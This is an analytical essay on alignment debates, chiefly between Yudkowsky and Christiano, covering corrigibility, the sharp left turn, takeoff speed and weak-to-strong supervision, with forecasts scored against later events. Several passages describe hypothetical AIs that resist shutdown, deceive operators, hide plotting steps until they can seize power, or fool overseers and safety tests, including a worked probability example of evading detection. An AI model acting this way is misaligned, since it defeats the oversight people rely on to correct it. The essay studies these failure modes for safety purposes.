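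Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, though it is 3 times 17. The superintelligence would have to keep acting on this belief even at a loss, and never learn to work around it, while reasoning normally about everything else. Yudkowsky thought such a mind was possible and fairly simple to describe, but he did not think developers could produce one by training on people's guesses about what would follow if 51 were prime. A weak model might learn those answers, but a stronger one that examined and rewrote its own reasoning would keep encountering the mistake.

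His other example was deference to aliens who eat babies. He could just about imagine a person of average intelligence deferring to them, as some people keep a childhood faith. He found it much harder to imagine in someone with an IQ of 1000 who could rewrite their own mind and understood the aliens exactly. Even if the aliens had instilled great respect for themselves in that person from childhood, he did not expect the person's own thinking to lead to obedience.

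A later commenter objected that the two examples differ from corrigibility. The belief about 51 fails because it is false, but no discovery about the world can refute a wish to leave other people in charge. The commenter also accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims about the aliens. Adults with settled values would not want to defer to them, but someone raised from the start to defer might not stop.

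The objection weakens the comparison with arithmetic but doesn't remove the worry, because deference can conflict with a mind's other aims even if it conflicts with no facts. The railway planner resists correction because its aim is to get a railway. A model with few strong aims of its own would have less reason to resist, so the worry depends largely on what other aims the model acquires in training.

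### What Christiano was relying on

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly answering a question that his scheme did not raise. He distinguished three:

- Can developers combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimization?
- How hard is it to learn to be corrigible? He would measure this by how much bigger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as doing its job.
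- If developers train a model to be corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to be corrigible in a new one?

He wrote that he did not care about the question of new situations. When asked about this later, he called the phrase "much too strong". He did care whether corrigibility and honesty carry over to new situations, but his scheme was meant to work even if they did not.

In effect, Christiano wanted to rely on continued training instead of assuming that deference would generalize as the system became more intelligent. A bear keeper taking this approach would test and train a tame cub at every stage of its growth rather than assume it would become a tame adult. The plan depends on the tests detecting that the bear is dangerous before it hurts anyone, which is why Christiano needed a worst-case guarantee.

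One reader thought that training a model to be corrigible on all inputs would be hard for the same reason it would be hard to train it to believe, falsely, that 51 is prime while doing well at everything else. If deference conflicts with good reasoning in many places, the model has to learn an exception for each, and may need more as it gets smarter. The added difficulty may stay small if deference is closer to a single habit.

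Another comment argued that nobody could train corrigibility without first having a clear concept of agency, since it is hard to say what a person wants if they constantly act against their own plans. Christiano compared training corrigibility to designing a sail, which requires knowing enough facts about wind but not having a complete definition of it.

### A ravine or a balance beam

In *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017, Christiano had explained why he expected corrigibility to last. He imagined an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. The agent turns off when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to at that moment, and it does not have to calculate that obedience will serve some larger purpose.

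Christiano contrasted this with an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and obeys only to further them. If its idea of those values is slightly wrong, the two become adversaries, because the agent will resist any correction it thinks would make the future worse. An agent that cares about short-term preferences can be wrong about a great deal and still know that people do not want it to lie to them. He thought that recognizing deception was easier than inventing it, and that a smarter agent would be better at predicting what its overseer would object to.

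Such an agent would also want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if it did not yet know exactly what those preferences were. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough tends to move closer. He compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

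A little arithmetic, with made-up numbers, shows what he needs. Suppose every round of training adds 2 points of error, and the system multiplies whatever error it inherited by k:

error in the next round = k × error in this round + 2.

A system is in the basin if k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the total error settles at 4 points, but if k is 1.1, it passes 100 points within twenty rounds.

The reader who had compared corrigibility to the belief about 51 also suspected that the broad basin was one of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", where a system behaves well while it is weak and betrays its operators once it can get away with it. He imagined a model that spends 99 percent of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1 percent on whether it is still in a test. In the toy calculation, suppose nobody can detect a tenth of the new error. With k at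 one half, the visible error settles at 3.6 points, but after twenty rounds the hidden error has reached 4 points and is still growing.

Christiano replied that a model waiting to betray its operators was never in the basin. The basin protects against gradual decline, so leaving it takes a distinct event, which other methods have to prevent. With informed oversight, for example, the overseer might use the model's 1 percent of scheming to work out which situations would trigger it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might also reveal the scheming. Training strengthens only what improves performance on it, so Christiano argued that any scheming would have to be tied up with useful machinery, which makes it easier to find.

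The reader had claimed that finding the scheming would require a complete understanding of the model. Christiano was right that this does not follow, since an inspector can find a smuggler's hidden compartment without understanding the whole ship. But the basin then offers less protection than its name suggests, because it deals only with honest mistakes. Preventing the scheming that most worries Yudkowsky still depends on the overseer's ability to detect it.

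In the 2017 post, Christiano had already granted that learned corrigibility is not enough to protect against failures in how a model learns. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, separates the idea of an agent that does only what its supervisors would approve of from the idea of building one through iterated amplification. Byrnes has always doubted that the amplification algorithms would work very well. Deference could therefore last even if amplification fails.

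### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares gave the worry about deference its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected that some team would eventually train an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, but whose alignment does not. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He called this a "sharp left turn".

The argument rests on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training push a model towards the same ways of forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, but they do not determine what the model will use those abilities for. Knowing how bridges stand up is as useful for demolishing them as for building them. Soares described good thinking as a well that systems slide into, and saw no similar well that would pull their goals towards human ones.

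He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The company teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. Both lessons seem to work. After the turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help it get whatever it wants. But it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when this is useful, because being shut down would stop it from getting what it wants.

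Like Yudkowsky, Soares took natural selection as his main precedent. People eventually understood that it had favoured having more descendants, but they did not adopt that goal, and they invented contraception. One commenter answered that human behaviour has carried over quite well, since we still tell stories, make friends and eat food as our ancestors did. AI developers can choose the situations in which they train a model, so they may be able to rely on similar continuity. Another commenter thought developers should look at how each person acquires values in a lifetime, because evolution shaped how people learn and did not train their goals directly.

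These replies weaken the precedent more than they weaken the argument about abilities and goals. They show that goals can carry over to new conditions, but Soares claims that nothing makes goals carry over as reliably as abilities do.

### Whether the turn has to be fast

The name suggests speed, and so does much of what Soares wrote. He described abilities that "leap forward" and improve quickly, and alignment that fails "in the same stroke". Some people had told him that no single system would take control of the future, because a larger organization would already have a slightly weaker AI. He answered that humans had sharply changed trends such as how fast and how high animals can travel. In that passage he clearly expected a jump.

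According to a footnote, however, he meant something more like intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees do not, rather than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and uses the added intelligence to do so again. At the end, he restated his position as the claim that abilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize really well. That claim compares how far each generalizes, without specifying how long the process takes.

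Soares expected the sharp left turn to be fast, but his central argument does not require that. If a model took ten years to move from games to biotechnology, its training could still leave its goals unsettled. Slower progress would give developers more time to notice problems and retrain the model, but this helps only if they can see what has gone wrong and correct its cause. One writer accepted that constant retraining would prevent a sharp left turn if AIs always had about the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but called that assumption dubious. Small increases in capability would not guarantee this similarity, because a system only slightly more able than its overseer may already think in different concepts.

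### The exchange over Christiano's plans

In a second essay that year, Soares criticized several other researchers' plans. Christiano had by then moved from iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a second system to report what the main AI knows. Soares discussed ELK through an imaginary conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

Soares saw two difficulties. The AI might gain abilities from something other than gradient descent, much as people accumulated technical knowledge in culture and textbooks while their genes changed very little. Training might then correct the new misbehaviour slowly or not at all. The AI might also begin to think in concepts that the reporting system could not interpret. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. Scanners that could read an ape's vision very well might be useless for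 reading a mathematician's thoughts about topology. If the reporting system did keep up, it would go through its own sharp left turn, and developers would have to keep it honest too.

Christiano replied in the comments that talk of a well of capabilities was too vague to be useful until Soares explained what happens inside it and why particular methods would fail there. He listed several ways a model might gain abilities outside gradient descent: it might search internally for good plans, patterns of thought might compete inside it, or it might work out better ways to think or invent new algorithms. He thought some of these posed real problems but none fundamentally changed the situation. If developers had succeeded up to that point, the model would be trying to remain aligned and would treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem to solve.

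Christiano also rejected the idea that a reporting system must decode an alien mind from outside. He wanted to update the reporter with each tiny step of gradient descent, by asking how to find a good reporter after the step if there was one before it. This is the same reasoning as in his 2017 induction. Soares's point about culture is strongest here, because a model could learn a great deal from its notes, or from a long stretch of thinking, between two training steps.

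The researcher John Wentworth objected that working only on failures one can describe concretely would miss the hard part if that part is finding a good description. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer who is fixing a known kind of attack that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Richard Ngo, whose views Soares had also criticized, gave Soares perhaps a 20 percent chance of being right. He said he understood why Soares was worried but not why he was so confident.

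### How exact safe motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book revived the argument by claiming that current methods would give AIs strange motives with disastrous results. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, answered in an essay that safe motives do not have to be exactly right or even very human. He accepted that an AI which pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would leave a world of almost no value. But he wanted developers to build a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power.

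Carlsmith compared this to recognizing cats. Adversarial examples show that an image classifier's concept of a cat differs from ours, but it still labels ordinary photographs well. The difference would matter more if someone used it to search for the most catlike image possible, because the search would push its concept to an extreme. He thought refusing to break a rule was more like labelling photographs. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some odd cases, and still be honest whenever it matters.

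Carlsmith's view also bears on one of Yudkowsky's reasons for calling deference anti-natural. Yudkowsky doubted that rules of behaviour would survive growing intelligence unless they could be expressed as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. A person with a firm rule against lying may refuse to tell one lie now even if this will lead them to tell five later, because they are not trying to minimize the number of lies. Carlsmith thought such an agent need not contradict itself at any given moment. It may lose something through inconsistency over time, but he thought the loss could be too small to create much pressure to change.

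Carlsmith also conceded that people will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that any rule will sometimes get in the way of those results. He said that an AI forbidden to lie might still find a way to take power without lying. Developers also have to give the rule the right weight, because an AI will override a rule that is too weak and may become too cautious to be useful if the rule is too strong. He listed among his concerns the possibility that corrigibility is anti-natural, and described it as largely a restatement of the point that power helps with almost any goal. He said that if AIs are smarter than people and have alien motives, relying on them to refuse power is extremely dangerous.

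Carlsmith's defence is also narrower than Christiano's hope. Carlsmith wanted AIs that are safe at a particular level of ability, on the tasks people actually give them, so that they can help make the next generation safe. Yudkowsky denied that training would produce deference that lasts as intelligence increases indefinitely. Both could be right if deference survives long enough for AIs to do useful safety research and breaks down later. The result would then depend on whether that research produces something better before the breakdown.

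### Testing in the lake

Corrigibility still attracts researchers because it doesn't require a full account of what is good. Nayebi (2026), in a machine ethics workshop paper, calls it a promising alternative to encoding all of human morality. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed training an AI to have deference as its only goal. An AI with no other goals would have nothing to protect from correction. Harms also argued that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers improve it.

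Harms later found serious flaws in his proposal. For example, his mathematical version of the goal would reward an AI for ruining the universe. He also came to think that the picture of a basin is misleading, because two AIs may behave almost alike and still have very different designs. Making an AI slightly more corrigible might then mean building an almost entirely new mind, and a change that large could take it out of the basin.

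Jeremy Gillen (2025), who had argued with Harms about this, made a broader case in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagined engineers who must build a cargo ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can only test it on a lake. They soon fix every leak that appears there. After that, they learn very little from further tests, and they need a theory of storms, salt and metal fatigue.

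An AI's deference to humans is severely tested once it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen suggested, for instance, that an AI might behave well by imagining what an overseer would say. If the imagined overseer does not get smarter along with the AI, the AI will eventually be able to fool it. Early tests would not reveal this problem, because the imagined overseer would still be clever enough then.

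Gillen considered the reply that developers could take the AI through all these changes slowly, testing and retraining it as they go, which is close to what Christiano proposed. He did not expect this to help much. By the time the AI discovers that it would prefer not to be corrigible, it may be clever enough to pass the tests. If developers do catch the problem, training on the bad example may hide it without removing it. Neither difficulty depends on a jump in ability. Gillen concluded that this path was almost certain to fail, though he admitted that someone trying to imagine flaws may overestimate their number. A commenter who had earlier argued for something like the basin now agreed that there wasn't much of one, but still hoped for real help from AIs of roughly human ability.

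The two sides also disagree about what today's models show. Carlsmith complained that pessimists count a model's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence, but not its good behavior. Soares had said in advance that he would not be reassured if models learned to answer moral questions correctly. He might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he did not say which levels, so nobody can check whether models have passed them. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the LessWrong user Raemon (2025) suggests that the book should have admitted that its confidence looks odd and comes partly from technical intuitions that readers may not share. Raemon adds that readers do not need that much confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless.

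Measurements would help more than intuitions. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues fit Gillen's worry that good behaviour may last only under certain conditions. But the run included no safety training, so the experiments could not show whether deliberately trained deference would have survived. Harms's proposal would be natural to test this way, but according to his interview with Robert Wiblin, essentially nobody has tried it.

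## The 2021 argument about takeoff speed and the record since

Developers can test a model's deference at every level of ability only if AI spends a reasonable time at each level. Christiano expected that it would, and argued in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that AI would transform the economy well before it became powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in the 2021 chatroom conversations, and Christiano soon joined in.

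### Why Christiano expected a gradual takeoff

Under Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output has to come before the first one-year doubling. Growth of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in successive years would pass, because output would reach 2.4 times its starting level without doubling in any one year. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year and then by 100 percent in one year would fail. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts searched the history of world output for exceptions to this pattern, and the most likely ones date from several thousand years BC.

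He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would be very valuable, so companies would use it, and most of the gain would come before the better one arrived. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern that he knew of.

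Christiano reasoned about AI research in the same way. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they take two years in total, so his gradual takeoff also ends in an explosion. But half of that time passes during the first doubling, when people can still see what is happening and react. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this would happen only once it was thousands of times faster.

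Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### How Yudkowsky replied

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have precursors but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He wrote that people can always look back and find something that developed continuously, but this doesn't mean that its effects were continuous.

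Christiano replied that new inventions usually start small. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and while it improved, aviation grew into an industry in which many people made modest advances. Even the atomic bomb took years and a couple of percent of American munitions spending, and the United States was already outspending every other country on weapons. He could accept the bomb as the outer limit of what AI might be like, but Yudkowsky was predicting something more extreme.

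Yudkowsky's favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to chip flint handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. Only a modest number of genes can have changed, so he inferred that a small change in design can give a mind abilities in many fields at once. He called whatever makes this possible a core of generality. In his view, an AI project might find such a core before less general systems had doubled the economy.

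Christiano thought the chimpanzee example was misleading because natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for their usefulness to people. Someone breeding animals for scientific work would get one far more useful than a chimpanzee long before getting a human. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage should already be valuable. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution and AI development select for different things, but he thought this showed only that AI might follow a different path from evolution, and gave no reason to expect a smooth one.

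Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to the source of their disagreement on 4 November, when Yudkowsky imagined an investor who cares only about running speed. For nearly all of history, such an investor would have ignored humans and tried to breed better cheetahs, because intelligence did not make anyone faster than a cheetah until people could build engines. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, the kind of AI that eventually matters might earn little until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. Christiano answered that AI only has to help the people who design robots and AI systems, even if it is not the best runner or factory robot itself. He expected even a mediocre research assistant to be spectacularly valuable.

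Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow steadily. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that is very sure it can hide everything no longer has that reason. As an invented example, suppose seizing power takes 100 steps and the operators must miss every one. An AI with a 95 percent chance of hiding each step has a 0.6 percent chance of hiding them all. At 99 percent per step the chance is 37 percent, and at 99.99 percent it is 99 percent. The operators might see an earlier, clumsier AI plotting, notice that the plotting had stopped, and conclude that their training had worked.

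Finally, Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming unusually good investors. Takeoff would be smooth only if people were already spending heavily on the line of research that leads to powerful AI. Otherwise, a small group could get far ahead by outspending everyone else on it. Yudkowsky doubted that the world works so well, since markets had reacted late to Covid-19. Christiano agreed that his view depended on something like this assumption. He predicted that any line of research close to transforming the world would have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021.

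### A chain reaction

Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each split causes an average of k more, a number called the multiplication factor, then after n generations the reaction is kⁿ times its starting size.

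A reaction that is multiplied by 0.999 each generation shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while one multiplied by 1.001 grows to about 22,000 times its original size. If AI can improve AI, a small gain in ability might likewise turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing.

The arithmetic shows that a threshold can exist without a large step in technology, but it doesn't show how much time people would have near the threshold. A generation of neutrons can last a thousandth of a second, so 10,000 of them take ten seconds. If a generation were a month-long round of AI research, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. The first doubling would take 58 years with a factor of 1.001 and less than two months with a factor of 1.5. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how long each round lasts and how quickly the factor rises once it has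 passed one. Christiano expected AI to spend years in between. Yudkowsky guessed a month or perhaps an hour, and did not think the difference mattered much.

### Two disputes about game-playing programs

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky often cited the win as a break in trend. Christiano at first thought the break was fairly small. Go programs had been improving by about one stone (the usual unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and part of AlphaGo's gain came from running on much more hardware.

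Christiano revised his opinion after working through DeepMind's figures. AlphaGo's successor was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he guessed that DeepMind had been about ten years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the history look smooth, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

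AlphaGo is evidence that AI progress can jump, and Christiano accepted this. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking up Go after hobbyists and small teams had worked on it. If he is right, such jumps should become rarer as investment in AI grows, because fewer neglected problems will be left for a well-funded newcomer to take up.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found another jump. A program called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. He wrote that if this was as large an advance as it looked, it falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. But the two programs had not reached the same level of play, and the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that EfficientZero needed only about a quarter as much play as the best comparable version of MuZero. Christiano estimated that the two previous years had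 brought gains of roughly four times and two times, so another fourfold gain was not unusual.

DeepMind then published a similar result, so the outsiders had not pulled ahead of the leading laboratory either. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a point. He said he had partly been carried away by exciting news, but that his view of AI had also allowed for a jump, while Christiano's had predicted none. The episode is slight evidence for smooth progress, and it shows that headline numbers can mislead people about whether a jump has occurred.

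### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with Christiano's views, without saying in advance which events would. Yudkowsky had trouble finding such events. He described his own story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. Current trends continue for a while in both stories.

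Economic growth could not settle the disagreement, even though Christiano had built his test around it. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the world was ending, because he thought law and bureaucracy limit the economy more than a shortage of ideas does. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes many months, and an AI that can build houses cheaply still needs permission to build them. Normal growth would therefore not count against him. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any disaster. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like evidence for Christiano's view, but he could win a bet against it only once the world was ending.

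This arrangement was fairer to Yudkowsky than it may seem, because a theory about the last stage of a process may predict little about earlier stages. But Christiano was right that it has a drawback. Someone who treats almost anything as possible in the near term will seldom be badly wrong, and shouldn't get much credit when something surprising happens.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also put the chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 4 percent.

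A gold medal would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, though Christiano added that neither had thought about the question carefully enough to justify such a large change. If there was no gold medal, the result would favor Christiano much less, because he had given that outcome 92 percent, only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84 percent.

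OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. The outcome meant that Yudkowsky had won, and a comment under the original post notes that Christiano confirmed it. A prediction market on the question also later resolved to yes.

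Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up better. In 2025, both systems solved the first five problems and failed on problem 6. A DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Under the rule Christiano had written beforehand, problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and the system did not solve it.

He had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, or to somewhat less than 50 if AI still could not solve the hardest problems. But he did not think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had been trying to automate proofs, and little money depended on it, so his argument about crowded and valuable fields did not apply.

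One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had warned that a gold might mean even less. Special-purpose programs could solve many geometry problems by brute force, so a narrow system might win in a lucky year. Wei attributed OpenAI's gold to a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The win is therefore better evidence about AI in general than the commenter had feared, and it makes Yudkowsky's higher estimate look more impressive.

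### Where the money went

Christiano's predictions have held up best on investment. In 2021 he imagined trillions of dollars going into AI and the hardware for it, largely in the hope of future profit, while Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company alone had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of that year. The most capable systems are also large language models from the best-funded laboratories, and no small group with a neglected idea has overtaken them.

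Christiano argued in 2023 that revenue was already evidence against a fast takeoff. Suppose that, on the fast view, AI's annual revenue could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion before the explosion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Revenue of $1 billion rules out the first two steps, which held a third of the probability, so the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. The factor is about 2.2 at $20 billion and 3 at $100 billion.

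Steven Byrnes objected that someone can believe in fast takeoff without predicting anything about the earnings of today's AI, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect today's kind of AI to stop short of transforming the world, so its growing impact has to count against them at some point. That seems right, but the factor of 2.2 depends entirely on the range he chose. The record so far doesn't count against someone who expected earnings to level off somewhere above $1 trillion.

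His more specific forecasts about money were less accurate. He expected competition to erode the profits of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. He also guessed that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex would bring in less than $10 million a year at first and that this revenue would double annually, reaching at most $160 million after four years. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its assistant, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised if such tools either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Claude Code's growth fits Yudkowsky's looser forecast better, although combined sales of all companies' programming assistants rose less abruptly.

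### Mathematics since the Olympiad

Mathematics now offers the best evidence for sudden impact. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people were mocking AI for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In July 2025 AI matched the best secondary-school students. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

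Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the annual rate was sixteen times that of the best earlier year. djbinder also found no sign that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which some people regard as easier results.

In 2021 Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. That did not happen in mathematics, at least if we measure progress by the number of famous problems AI has solved. There was no long period in which AI solved a tenth as many of these problems as it does now.

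The underlying ability may still have grown steadily. If the difficulty of famous problems lies between 95 and 105 on some scale, and AI starts at 80 and gains 10 points a year, it solves none of them for a year and a half and all of them in the following year. This case fits Yudkowsky's claim that 95 percent of the technology can have almost none of the impact, but it doesn't fit his expectation of a neglected prototype, because the systems that solved the problems came out of the most heavily funded research in AI.

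### Whether AI progress has sped up

Measurements of ability itself show acceleration rather than a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of AI progress. Three of the four gave strong evidence of a speed-up, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. For newer models, the estimated doubling time is three and a half months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

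Christiano's account of takeoff includes acceleration, and Yudkowsky's permits it, so these results don't favor either account. The sharpest change appears in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. In 2021 Christiano asked whether graphs of loss would look unusual once AI reached the supposed core of generality. Yudkowsky would not commit to an answer. He said the decisive technology might show no big jump on familiar tasks and still improve much faster on others.

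OpenAI published such a graph in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed its figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

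gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and in 2026 it fixed the problem and used two years of accumulated research at once. A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If ideas accumulate at a steady pace, and a laboratory uses none of them for two years and then all of them within six months, its models improve during those six months at five times the steady rate. Catching up could therefore account for most of the change without any acceleration in research.

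Other measures suggest that the break is not general. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve for comparison and noted that loss leaves out everything a model later learns through reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of ability stayed on trend, unlike OpenAI's loss. To explain the difference, METR, where Cotra and Denain work, hypothesises that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

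Companies can also speed up at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, observed in November 2026 that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company led for a while after its speed-up. An observer who saw only the best model at any time might conclude that the whole field had doubled its pace twice, when each company had done so once. This looks more like the spread of one successful method than a chain reaction.

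The chain reaction remains possible, and evidence of it would appear in AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic's staff estimated that one of the company's models, Mythos Preview, made them around four times as productive, and a METR survey gave a figure of around two. Both estimates were reported with caveats, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast does not speed up the whole field by the same factor. But these models are the useful, imperfect research assistants that Christiano predicted, and they arrived before any AI that could do research without people.

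Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress will accelerate once AI does all of this research, even if the supply of computing power stays the same. Better AI would do more research and produce still better AI, and each round might be faster than the last. Davidson took METR's November assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate. A speed-up that depends on ever more chips would be easier to foresee and slow down than one that needs only better software.

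### Economic growth

Christiano based his test on economic growth, which has barely changed. World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, far below the rate required to double in four years. Both views allowed for ordinary growth at this stage, so this favours neither, although it was Yudkowsky who had said that growth would remain ordinary while AI became very capable.

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that the prediction would then simply have been wrong. By November 2026 he gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed development. If world output grew 3 percent a year for three years, it would have to grow about 83 percent in the fourth to double by November 2027. If superintelligence arrives that soon and quickly transforms the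 economy, a four-year doubling will not come before the first one-year doubling, even if AI's abilities have risen evenly, because nobody can build factories and power stations fast enough.

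## How well weaker overseers supervise stronger systems

Christiano's induction depends on how far a model can get ahead of its overseer before supervision fails. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this limit, mostly by having a weak AI supervise a stronger one. Whether AI changes the economy smoothly or suddenly does not settle whether developers can supervise their next model.

Such experiments test his fallback, an overseer nearly as smart as the model in training, rather than the stronger overseer that amplification is meant to produce. Their results give some idea of how close the overseer's ability must be to the model's for supervision to work.

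### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues had larger models learn from a small model's labels, mistakes included. To find out how well each larger model could do with perfect supervision, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

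If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

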